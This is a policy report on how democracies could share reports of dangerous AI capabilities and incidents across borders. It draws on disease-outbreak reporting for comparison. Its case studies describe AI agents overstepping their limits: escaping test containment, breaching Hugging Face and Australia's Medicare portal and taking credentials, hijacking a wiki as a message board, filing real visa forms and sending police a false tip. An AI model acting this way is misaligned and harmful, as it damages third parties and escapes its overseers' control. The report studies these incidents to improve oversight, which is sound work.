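# Designing cross-border reporting of dangerous AI capabilities and incidents among democracies

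## What would be reported, and by whom

Cross-border AI reporting means one government telling another that an AI model can do something dangerous, or that an AI system has caused or nearly caused serious harm. At the end of 2026, democracies have no settled way of doing this. A government may learn of a danger or incident from an intelligence partner, a report required by national law, a company that chooses to disclose it, or a newspaper. In October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot in which countries would share reports of AI failures and near misses. Finland and Norway said expert talks would follow, though without a timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

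The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was one in the spring of 2026. Which models qualify changes as models improve, so the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a China-based body with contributors in several countries, defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold for size or computing power. The company that trains a frontier model is its developer.

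A capability evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can do something dangerous, such as find and exploit software flaws or help make a weapon. For example, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI tested unreleased models on cryptography and found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or crossed a boundary people had set for it. For example, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during one of the company's internal security tests, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little human help) got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not, such as when an agent finds an open route out of its test environment and an engineer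 closes it before the agent can use it.

Whether an event counts as an incident can depend on the definition used. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and filed 20 incomplete applications between May and August. The department processed none of them. Under a definition that counts crossed boundaries, this was an incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, would call it a near miss, which they treat as a type of incident. The World Internet Conference counts only events with consequences such as injury, disrupted infrastructure or lost property, so under its definition there was probably nothing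 to report. Three governments could each adopt one of these definitions in good faith, and the figures they exchanged would not be comparable.

### Incident reports and capability reports

Governments would be passing two quite different kinds of message, and an arrangement built for one will handle the other badly.

An incident report describes what an AI system did, to whom, when, and whether the incident is still going on. Most of its value is lost within hours or days. Early on, the system may still hold stolen passwords and the victim may still have time to disconnect a machine, while the logs that would show what happened may be gone within a week. A rough report on the first day is usually worth more to the victim than a complete one a month later, even if parts of it turn out to be wrong.

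A capability report describes what a model can do, and it may come before anyone has suffered harm. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) gives the example of Mythos 5, whose potential for cyberattacks worried Anthropic enough to slow its release. Such a report stays useful for longer. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) posted on December 5, the two companies explained that the cryptographic weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The remedy is to move to newer encryption, and the companies expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The defenders' work therefore takes months or years, but they do not know how long they have. As the companies note, "American labs are not the only research labs," and someone else may find the same weakness.

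A capability report can help attackers. An expert who learns which algorithm is weak knows where to look, and even knowing that a weakness exists is useful. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore restricted access to their findings and withheld the methods and exact dates of discovery. But vagueness can also make a threat hard to assess. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of mixed messages from companies and agencies in which even security specialists struggled to judge how serious the threat was, while the price of Bitcoin plunged. An incident report can also contain secrets, such as an unpatched software flaw, but the sender can normally remove them and still tell the victim enough to act. That is much harder with a capability report, because the secret is the whole content.

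One event can call for both an urgent warning and a slower report. Hugging Face needed to know at once that agents were in its systems. Governments elsewhere had no intruder to remove, but they had reason to want to know that a developer's agents could defeat the developer's own containment. That information can wait for a careful write-up and should probably go to fewer people.

### From developer to operator

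Before these cases, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a clearinghouse through which developers, US agencies and other private companies would share early information about capabilities useful for both attack and defence. That process was designed for one country. A cross-border report goes first from the developer to the home government, meaning the government of the country where the developer has its headquarters. It then goes to partner governments, which are the others in the arrangement, and finally to the operators who must act on it, such as hospitals, banks, network owners and software maintainers. An affected government is the government of any country where an incident causes or could cause harm, whether or not that government is a partner.

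The cryptographic findings followed this whole route, starting when Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about them. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography already in use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms and referred questions about the discoverer to the NSA. The NCSC then advised British organisations to treat the move to newer encryption as urgent.

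By the time the message reached operators, it had become an instruction with very little reasoning. In its guidance, the NSA told those running the most sensitive US networks to find and remove several encryption methods, but Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the agency did not say anyone had broken or weakened those methods. This may well be the right way to treat a finding this dangerous, but it means that operators act on trust in the sender because they cannot check the evidence.

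The developer, its home government and partner governments each have information that the others lack. The developer has the model, the logs and the test results, so only it can find out how reliably the model repeats what it did, but it seldom knows which foreign systems are exposed. The home government can compare results from different developers. Anthropic and OpenAI made their discoveries separately, so an agency that hears from both can see a pattern where each company sees one result. The home government also has intelligence about which adversaries might soon develop the same capabilities. A partner government knows its own country's systems. Whitehouse, for example, could tell reporters that newer encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and a figure like that helps to turn a general warning into a plan.

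Operators know what is running on their machines and may notice an incident before the developer does. GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, lists breached companies, independent researchers, government evaluators and AI firms as sources from which the public learned of recent incidents. A sensible design lets operators send reports to developers as well as receive them.

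Because the knowledge is split up like this, no party can make up for another's failure. If the developer keeps quiet, its government has nothing to pass on. If the home government sits on the report, its partners do not know there is anything to ask for, and if a partner receives the report but never turns it into advice, the hospital's software stays unchanged. If each of the three handovers works nine times in ten, the report gets all the way through about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The delays at each step also add up. Failures leave no trace, so a partner that hears nothing for six months cannot tell whether there was nothing to report or reports are not getting through.

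Aviation provides some evidence that overlapping reporting channels catch incidents a single channel would miss. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most of the reports come through one main system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supply 7% of all reports and add detail to another 7% already received from elsewhere. A bird strike is much easier to recognise than a misbehaving AI agent, so 91% is not a realistic expectation for AI incidents.

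### American developers, harm anywhere

Most frontier developers are in the United States. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and xAI signed the White House's accord on advanced AI in September 2026. Their systems can cause harm in any country with computers. When an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, the company waited a month after discovering the breach before writing to a general public inbox.

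The home government and the affected government will often be the same for the United States, but for nearly every other country they will almost always differ, which is what makes cross-border reporting hard. The US government hears of incidents first and decides which other governments to tell. Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly obliges a company to report an AI system's escape. The White House has told developers to disclose incidents immediately, but the process it is designing, as Hoefer describes it, sends those reports to federal officials. An Australian minister gets nothing from that process unless an American official chooses to pass the report on. The European Union is a partial exception, since its AI Act requires the developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the EU's own AI Office.

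The home government also has reasons other than embarrassment to withhold information. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for frontier AI, describes a dilemma in which the capabilities that most justify restriction, such as finding software flaws automatically, are also the ones allied defenders need to have themselves. A full capability report to an ally reveals part of what the restriction was meant to protect.

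Partners have less to trade. They can share what they know about harm in their own countries, catch incidents that a developer has missed, and do technical testing. It is uncertain whether that is enough to keep information flowing to them.

Government bodies called AI institutes carry out the testing of advanced AI models. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Since November 2024 they have belonged to an international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network works on how to test models well and published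 its first guide to good practice in 2026. It does not serve as an alarm system, and AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) still listed what information evaluators should share as an open question. The members also have national loyalties. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says CAISI will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests".

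### Why democracies, and what that leaves out

The practical case for limiting an arrangement to democracies is that some of them already exchange secrets every day. The Five Eyes (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) have shared intelligence for decades. In June 2026 they jointly warned that AI able to supercharge cyberattacks was months from public release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are 'months' away*). The NCSC heard about the cryptographic discovery through existing channels that were not set up for AI.

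A developer that gives test results to a foreign government will also want a remedy if an official leaks them to a local rival, and independent courts can provide one. A free press makes concealment risky. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Press inquiries are a weak safeguard, but countries without a free press don't have even that protection.

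It is not always clear which countries count as democracies. Singapore, whose prime minister proposed the October pilot, has had the same governing party since independence. A larger drawback is that Chinese developers would be outside the arrangement. If one of them found the same cryptographic weakness, or lost control of an agent that then attacked a hospital in Lyon, the members would have to discover it for themselves. Yet Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax are all listed as contributors to the World Internet Conference report, which calls for coordinated incident reporting and finds that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed have reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

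Democracies could leave China out of a reporting arrangement and still talk to it. In September 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a proposal for the United States and China to warn each other of dangerous AI incidents, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). A narrow emergency line like this could operate alongside a fuller exchange among allies. It would suit incident reports far better than capability reports, since few governments will describe a new weapon to a rival.

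### Four conditions

Any reporting regime, for AI or anything else, depends on trust, secrecy rules, incentives and speed.

The sender has to trust the recipient not to leak the report or use it for commercial gain, and the recipient has to trust the report enough to spend money acting on it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, calls for clear governance and demonstrated value to participants, on the view that promises of cooperation alone will not sustain sharing. Secrecy rules determine who may read a report and who may pass it on. They need to be strict enough to keep the report from attackers who could use it, but loose enough to let it reach operators.

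Whether anyone files a report depends on their incentives. Wei and Heim observe that few reporting systems serve both learning and punishment, because people who expect a fine do not volunteer their mistakes. A company that reports early also risks losing customers and lowering its share price, which a competitor can avoid by staying silent.

The delay before a given government learns of an event has two parts. Detection delay is the time from the event to its discovery by someone able to report it, and notification delay is the time from that discovery until the government hears. A legal deadline can shorten only notification delay, such as the month OpenAI let pass before it wrote to Australia, because nobody can report an event they don't yet know about.

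## How AI incidents in 2026 reached the governments they affected

The breach of Australia's Medicare portal is the best-documented AI incident of 2026. In November the government tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts them in order.

### Australia's Medicare portal

OpenAI asked an experimental model, which it never meant to release, a question about government spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria, expecting it to use published statistics. Early on June 19, Australian time, the model tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then found a way into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to the government agency Services Australia. (It was still June 18 in the United States, so published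 accounts give both dates.) According to a company statement reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model ran commands and took internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

OpenAI did not notice the Medicare incident for weeks. After the Hugging Face breach in July, it searched through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and by August 12 its security team had written up the incident. OpenAI told no one in Australia until September 10, when it sent an email at 2.42am to an address that Services Australia keeps for the public to report security flaws.

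Nobody at the agency saw the email until a routine sweep of the inbox the following afternoon, almost 36 hours later. Staff began checking the claim after the weekend, on Monday, September 14, and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The news reached the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, then made it public in a speech to the United Nations, as Hollingworth (2026) reported on September 24 in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*.

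The news reached the prime minister's office at least 38 days after OpenAI's discovery. OpenAI accounted for 29 of those days and the Australian government for nine. Albanese reasonably complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the company's delay, but a stricter deadline for OpenAI would not have shortened the delay within his own government.

The email's wording probably made the incident seem less urgent. It described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing, as an outside researcher would after finding a bug. It also explained that a model had used the flaw to read files on the server, but it went to an inbox for tips about possible problems, and staff handled it at the usual speed for a tip.

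The first notice also seems to have been wrong about whether the model had accessed credentials, which matters to a defender. OpenAI wrote in the notice that its review had found no evidence of such access, but its September 28 statement lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI had investigated for four weeks before sending the notice, so the apparent error weakens the case for having waited.

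That statement, OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), was also an apology. OpenAI had planned to give the agencies a detailed account after completing its investigation, but conceded that it "should have shared preliminary findings sooner" (quoted in Human Resources Director, *OpenAI apologises to Australia for AI breaches*, 2026). A week later, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company had learned it is "better to inform, even with partial information". *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that Kwon promised immediate notice and regular updates in future, and a review of agent testing back to November 2025. Kwon also said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

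OpenAI's agents had also interacted with three other Australian bodies, which learned of it on different dates. The company told the Victorian Department of Health on September 10, the same day as Services Australia. The crime statistics bureau of New South Wales heard on September 18. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, where the agents had tried and failed to get past access controls, did not hear until September 24, when the story was already in the Australian press. OpenAI said this last case fell below its threshold for disclosure. The company had set that threshold itself, and by most definitions a failed attempt to get past a government's access controls is at least a near miss.

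### Hugging Face

Hugging Face learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems before OpenAI did. Most of the dates here come from OpenAI's technical report on the case. The agents got onto the public internet on July 8 and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

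On July 19 a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI. Staff investigating it found Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to its own break-in. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI learned it was the attacker. Hugging Face also had the name of an OpenAI server in its own evidence. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21.

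The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI understood what had happened. The US government therefore learned of the attack from the victim within nine days of its start, presumably in a report that didn't name OpenAI. If breached companies had a quick way to ask frontier developers whether an attacking agent was theirs, it might have saved several days. GovAI recommends something similar, calling for more reliable attribution of agents.

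OpenAI had earlier chances to catch the problem itself. On June 27, an alert led staff to agents using an internal server in unintended ways, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of that server. They took it offline, and on July 6 OpenAI reported the software flaw to JFrog, the maker of the server's software. Testing resumed on July 7, and the agents got out again the next day by another route. OpenAI now says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

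JFrog heard within a day of the discovery on July 5, whereas Services Australia waited at least 29 days. Security teams routinely tell software makers about flaws in their products, and they know whom to contact and have little to be embarrassed about. No company had previously told a foreign government that its agent had broken into that government's systems. A reporting arrangement might also have caught the July 5 discovery, a near miss that came six days before the agents got into Hugging Face, but it is doubtful that any government would have acted on it in that time.

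OpenAI also notified the European Union's AI Office of the breach. The date of that notice is unclear, so the delay cannot be calculated. Fischer and Presta report that the office judged the information it received insufficient.

Outsiders have checked part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI let three investigators, two from the research group METR and one from Redwood Research, work at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concentrated on July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope. The missed warnings of June 27 and July 5 fall outside that period, so the evidence about them is mainly OpenAI's own account.

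### The thinner cases

In another incident earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents took over a communally edited German website and used it as a message board. The company did not acknowledge this until September 5, after a news investigation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, writes that the company had kept quiet for weeks. MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) calls the site Wikipedia in Germany, while the other accounts describe it as a wiki.

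MLex also quotes OpenAI as saying it was "working with dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide on these issues". OpenAI had by then known about the Medicare breach for more than three weeks, and it emailed Services Australia four days after making the statement.

Much less is public about Google's case. The three Gemini intrusions happened while an outside laboratory was running a test, so at least two organisations were in a position to notice and report them. The Indian Express reported the intrusions in September, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Google had waited nearly two months, which puts the intrusions around July. It is unclear whether or when Google told any government.

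Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four intrusions in which a Claude model broke into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. UK government testers reported a separate incident. A government that runs its own tests can be the first to know about an incident, but other governments still have to wait to be notified.

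Anthropic disclosed two odder incidents in October. In one, according to Hoefer, an Anthropic model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Counting from when it noticed the tip, Anthropic roughly kept to the standard its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, had described at the Sydney inquiry, where he said it would have told Australia about a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". The police still complained about a delay of around two months, because it made no difference to them whether Anthropic had known about the tip during that time.

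The other incident involved the visa forms, which Anthropic reported to the government itself. It is unclear when Anthropic noticed them, but the first form dated from May, about five months before the public heard of it in October.

### The delays compared

The published dates give the following delays, with Australian dates in Australian time and notification delay running to the affected government.

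| Incident | Event | Discovery | First known notice to any government | Notice to affected government | Public disclosure | Detection delay | Notification delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 10; prime minister's office nine days later | September 24 | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days; at least 38 to the prime minister's office |
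| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | July 11–13 | Hugging Face by July 16; OpenAI July 20 | Hugging Face to the FBI, by July 20 | Same; EU AI Office, date unclear | July 16 (breach); July 21 (OpenAI's role) | Up to 5 days for Hugging Face; 9 for OpenAI | Less than 9 days |
| German wiki (OpenAI) | Earlier in 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September 5 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Three companies (Google) | Around July | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September | Unclear | Unclear; nearly two months to the public |
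| Four test intrusions (Anthropic) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | July 30 to September 9 | Unclear | Unclear |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | July | Late September | Early October | Early October | October | About two months | Two weeks at most |
| Visa forms (Anthropic) | May and August | Unclear | By October | By October | October | Unclear | Unclear; about five months from first form to public |

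Only three of the seven rows have enough dates for any calculation. The gaps are themselves a finding, because the companies and governments concerned must know most of the missing dates.

Where dates are available, detection was usually the slowest step. If OpenAI had written to Australia within three days of discovering the Medicare breach, and the message had reached the prime minister's office a day later, the total delay would have fallen from 92 days to 58, but 54 of those days would still have passed before OpenAI knew of the breach. Services Australia seems not to have noticed the intrusion either, as its staff took until September 15 to confirm that the flaw existed. Detection also accounted for nearly all the delay in Philadelphia. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts, but staff did not understand what they meant. The visa forms also look like a detection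 problem, since some of them were on a government website from May, but this is a guess because no discovery date is available. The root failure in Anthropic's four test intrusions was that the people running the tests believed the models were offline, which gave them little reason to look for victims.

OpenAI attributes the 29-day delay in the Medicare case to its decision to finish the inquiry first. That is understandable, since lawyers and engineers both dislike putting unconfirmed facts in writing. But OpenAI could have sent a two-line warning on August 12 and a fuller account later.

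Australia lost up to nine more days because there was no known contact. OpenAI might have done better to telephone, or to write to the country's cyber agencies as well. But Australia had not told frontier developers where they could send such a message at any hour and get an answer, and nobody had thought they would need to send one.

The Gemini and wiki cases both became public through journalists, and the gap in both was the lack of a duty to report. It is harder to say how much such a duty would have changed. OpenAI notified the EU, which has a reporting law, about a breach that Californian officials said fell below their state's threshold. This is consistent with the EU law having some effect, but it is weak evidence because it is a single case and the company was already publishing everything.

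### What governments asked for afterwards

Singapore hosted the first collective response at its International Cyber Week, where K Shanmugam, the minister for national security, met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and others on October 13. According to AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026), Singapore and many other countries mainly asked for immediate transparency, because governments need to know exactly what has happened in real time. Shanmugam also asked for early warning when incidents occur. Countries demanded faster reporting from Anthropic and OpenAI at a closed-door meeting, according to Ng's *Singapore International Cyber Week* (2026).

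It is hard to report both "exactly" and "in real time." OpenAI spent 29 days trying to be exact. A government that wants speed has to say openly that it will accept mistakes in a first report and not hold them against the sender. Otherwise, companies will again delay reports to make them exact.

The European Commission's AI Office already had a notice from OpenAI. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly also asked both OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Accounts conflict on whether an investigation has begun. Fischer and Presta write that the AI Office opened one into the Hugging Face case. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December. Most likely,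 the autumn inquiry was a request for information and the formal stage has yet to begin.

Australia has promised the most. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by its Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), covers the government's own conduct as well as the company's, with chapters on how agencies escalate an incident and share information with each other. That was the right scope, given the nine days. Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on November 10.

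The same day, Albanese announced an AI safety regulator that would enforce standards on every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*). Companies would have to notify the government rapidly of incidents, including "misaligned behavior" that conflicts with the developer's intentions. Those that break the standards would face financial penalties, which the government has yet to specify.

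None of this is law yet. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review's recommendations ask officials to consider time limits for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, but set no rule or start date. In the transcript of his *Press conference* after a meeting with state leaders, Prime Minister Albanese says that parliament will legislate national AI laws early next year. It is also unclear whether the June breach broke any existing Australian law. If another agent got into a government portal now, Australia would be relying on OpenAI's promise to do better and on what its rivals think they should report.

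The plan's leverage comes from access to the Australian market. That should work on OpenAI and Anthropic, which both want to expand there. It would do little about a developer that sells nothing in Australia but whose agent still reaches computer systems there.

### Incidents nobody has disclosed

All these cases are public because somebody disclosed them, and undisclosed cases could look quite different. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because the Hugging Face incident led it to search its old records. If Hugging Face had not noticed its intruders, OpenAI might have had no reason to search, and Australia might still not know about the breach.

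The delays are probably worse than the known dates suggest, because an incident enters the record only after someone finds it, and the record for a recent year is always missing the incidents that take longest to find. A list of OpenAI's incidents made on August 1 would have included Hugging Face, which took about a week to detect, but not the Medicare breach, which was already six weeks old. Some incidents from 2026 will be discovered in 2027, with longer delays than any described here. OpenAI's review, which goes back to November 2025, may find a few of them.

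The public record is also biased in the other direction, because it omits successful reports that were kept secret. Some companies may have called the right official within an hour of an incident, and governments do have classified channels for such reports. Neither outsiders nor partner governments that weren't told can count these cases.

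## Why governments report or conceal: lessons from disease outbreaks

Governments have been trying to get each other to report disease since 1851, when the first international sanitary conference met to deal with cholera. *Policy challenges in the provision of COVID-19 border screening* (2026) describes the bargain that grew out of it, in which a state would give early notice of an outbreak and other states would limit the damage their health measures did to its trade. But Baker and Fidler (2006) write in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* that under the 1969 regulations, states frequently failed to report and routinely applied excessive restrictions on trade and travel.

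Disease outbreaks pose a reporting problem similar to that of AI incidents. The government that learns of an outbreak first has reasons not to report it, and the people who most need the warning live in other countries.

### How the International Health Regulations work

The current rules are the International Health Regulations, which the members of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, adopted in 2005 after the SARS epidemic. They took effect in June 2007 and now have 197 states parties.

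Under WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005), every country names a National IHR Focal Point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. WHO also runs contact points, and both sides must keep their details current and confirm them every year. Australia had no equivalent contact point for AI developers when OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach arrived.

When a clinic sees something odd, its report goes up through local and regional offices to the national level, where officials should assess an urgent event within 48 hours. They use a flowchart called Annex 2. Smallpox, polio from wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype and SARS are the four diseases that WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* treats as notifiable in all circumstances. (Some AI proposals copy this idea of an always-notify list.) For other events, officials answer four questions:

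1. Is the public health impact serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Under the International Health Regulations, a country assesses a health event using four questions: whether its public health impact is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk of international spread, and whether there is a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of finishing the assessment. The main strength of this design is that officials can answer all four questions without knowing what is making people ill. The fourth question is strange because it makes the punishment a government fears a reason to report.

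The deadlines are looser than they look. The 24 hours start only when the assessment ends, and the 48 hours come from an annex on what national health services should be able to do. According to a WHO compilation (2023), India, New Zealand and the United States proposed starting the 48 hours when the focal point receives the relevant information. The final amended text, in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), leaves that out. A government can therefore meet its 24-hour deadline weeks after a doctor first noticed something. Britain's procedure shows how delays can arise even in a well-run system. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, when a disease is always notifiable, the focal point asks the health department to sign off and then notifies WHO within 24 hours of confirmation,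 though it may discuss a strongly suspected case earlier.

WHO does not have to wait for any of this. It may use reports from other sources, such as newspapers or doctors, and ask the country concerned to verify them. The country then has 24 hours to send at least an initial reply, along with whatever information it has. Other states that find imported cases should also tell WHO within 24 hours, so a government that stays silent can expect its neighbours to report the outbreak.

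Governments that report also get some protection. WHO generally may not share an official notification with other states until one of several conditions applies, such as WHO confirming international spread or declaring an emergency. A country unsure whether an event qualifies for notification can consult WHO on the same confidential terms.

WHO's Director-General can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting the affected country and a committee of outside experts, even if the country still disagrees after 48 hours. The declaration comes with recommendations on matters such as travel, which states are free to ignore. WHO's amended *International Health Regulations (2005)* set no penalty for failing to report, and arbitration applies only to states that have accepted it.

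### What happened to countries that reported, and to those that didn't

On February 11, 2003, China's health ministry told WHO about 300 cases and five deaths from the disease now known as SARS. It later acknowledged that the outbreak had begun 87 days before that report, on November 16, 2002. Later in February 2003, an infected doctor travelled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong, and the virus eventually reached 29 countries and infected more than 8,000 people, as McAlarnen, Smith and colleagues (2014) recount in *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global Outbreak Reporting*.

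China had broken no rule by waiting, because the 1969 Regulations by then covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Baker and Fidler attribute the silence partly to fear that disclosure would hurt the economy and foreign trade. That fear was realistic, since hotels in China lost 80% of their guests during the outbreak, according to *Trust, risk, and the challenge of information sharing during a health emergency*. But silence only postponed the loss, and probably increased it by letting the virus spread.

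The new rules were in force when COVID-19 emerged. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request, reconstructed the first weeks in a report of May 2021. On December 30, 2019, health officials in Wuhan sent hospitals two urgent notices about a pneumonia of unknown cause. The notices leaked, and by the next day the news had reached officials in Taiwan and appeared in both a disease-alert mailing list and WHO's scans of news sites. WHO asked China for verification on January 1 and got its answer on January 3, about a day late. China confirmed on January 20 that the virus was passing between people. WHO's expert committee met on January 22 and 23 but could not agree, and the Director-General declared an emergency on January 30. The panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by the committee's first meeting,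 eight days earlier.

Unofficial sources enabled WHO to start asking questions within two days of the leak. They were much less useful for learning the most important facts, such as how easily the virus spread, because people in Wuhan had those. Talwar, Griffith and colleagues (2026) write in *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* that local delays in reporting the outbreak and its extent held up the global response by several weeks. An earlier declaration might not have helped much either, since the panel found that most governments spent February waiting to see what would happen.

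When South Africa followed the Regulations in November 2021, other countries responded with travel bans. Scientists in the region had found a heavily mutated variant of the coronavirus, and South Africa reported it to WHO on November 24. Britain announced the next day that it was suspending flights from six southern African countries, and the European Union and the United States announced restrictions on November 26, the day WHO named the variant Omicron. South Africa's foreign ministry said the bans amounted to "punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing". Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken before South Africa's report, so the bans came too late to keep it out of Europe.

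The reaction was predictable, because close to a quarter of states had imposed trade or travel barriers against WHO's advice in both the 2009 influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola outbreak, according to *Provoking Barriers* (Worsnop, 2017). Worsnop argues that declaring an emergency may itself lead to more barriers. If so, WHO's strongest alert also makes reporting an outbreak more damaging for the country that does it.

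Indonesia's dispute with WHO was over virus samples. For decades, countries had sent influenza viruses to a WHO network of laboratories, which passed them to vaccine makers. Around the start of 2007, while H5N1 bird flu was killing Indonesians, the government stopped sending its viruses because it had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain and expected that it couldn't afford the vaccine.

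WHO's members did not settle the dispute until 2011, when they adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Under it, countries share influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic, and companies that receive them sign contracts with WHO agreeing to give something in return. A vaccine maker might promise to donate a tenth of its output during a pandemic or reserve it at an affordable price. Companies that use the virus-sharing network also pay towards preparedness each year.

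### Has reporting become faster?

The standard measurement of outbreak reporting delays is *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan, Brewer and colleagues, PNAS, 2010). They reviewed every outbreak WHO had announced in its *Disease Outbreak News* between 1996 and 2009 and estimated when each one started. Across the 281 outbreaks in their analysis, the median delay from that estimated start was 23 days to discovery and 32 days to public communication.

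Discovery improved by 7.3% a year and communication by 6.2%. These figures come from hazard ratios, so on any given day an undiscovered outbreak was about 7% more likely to be discovered than a comparable one a year earlier. Only one of WHO's six regions, the Western Pacific, showed a statistically significant improvement in discovery.

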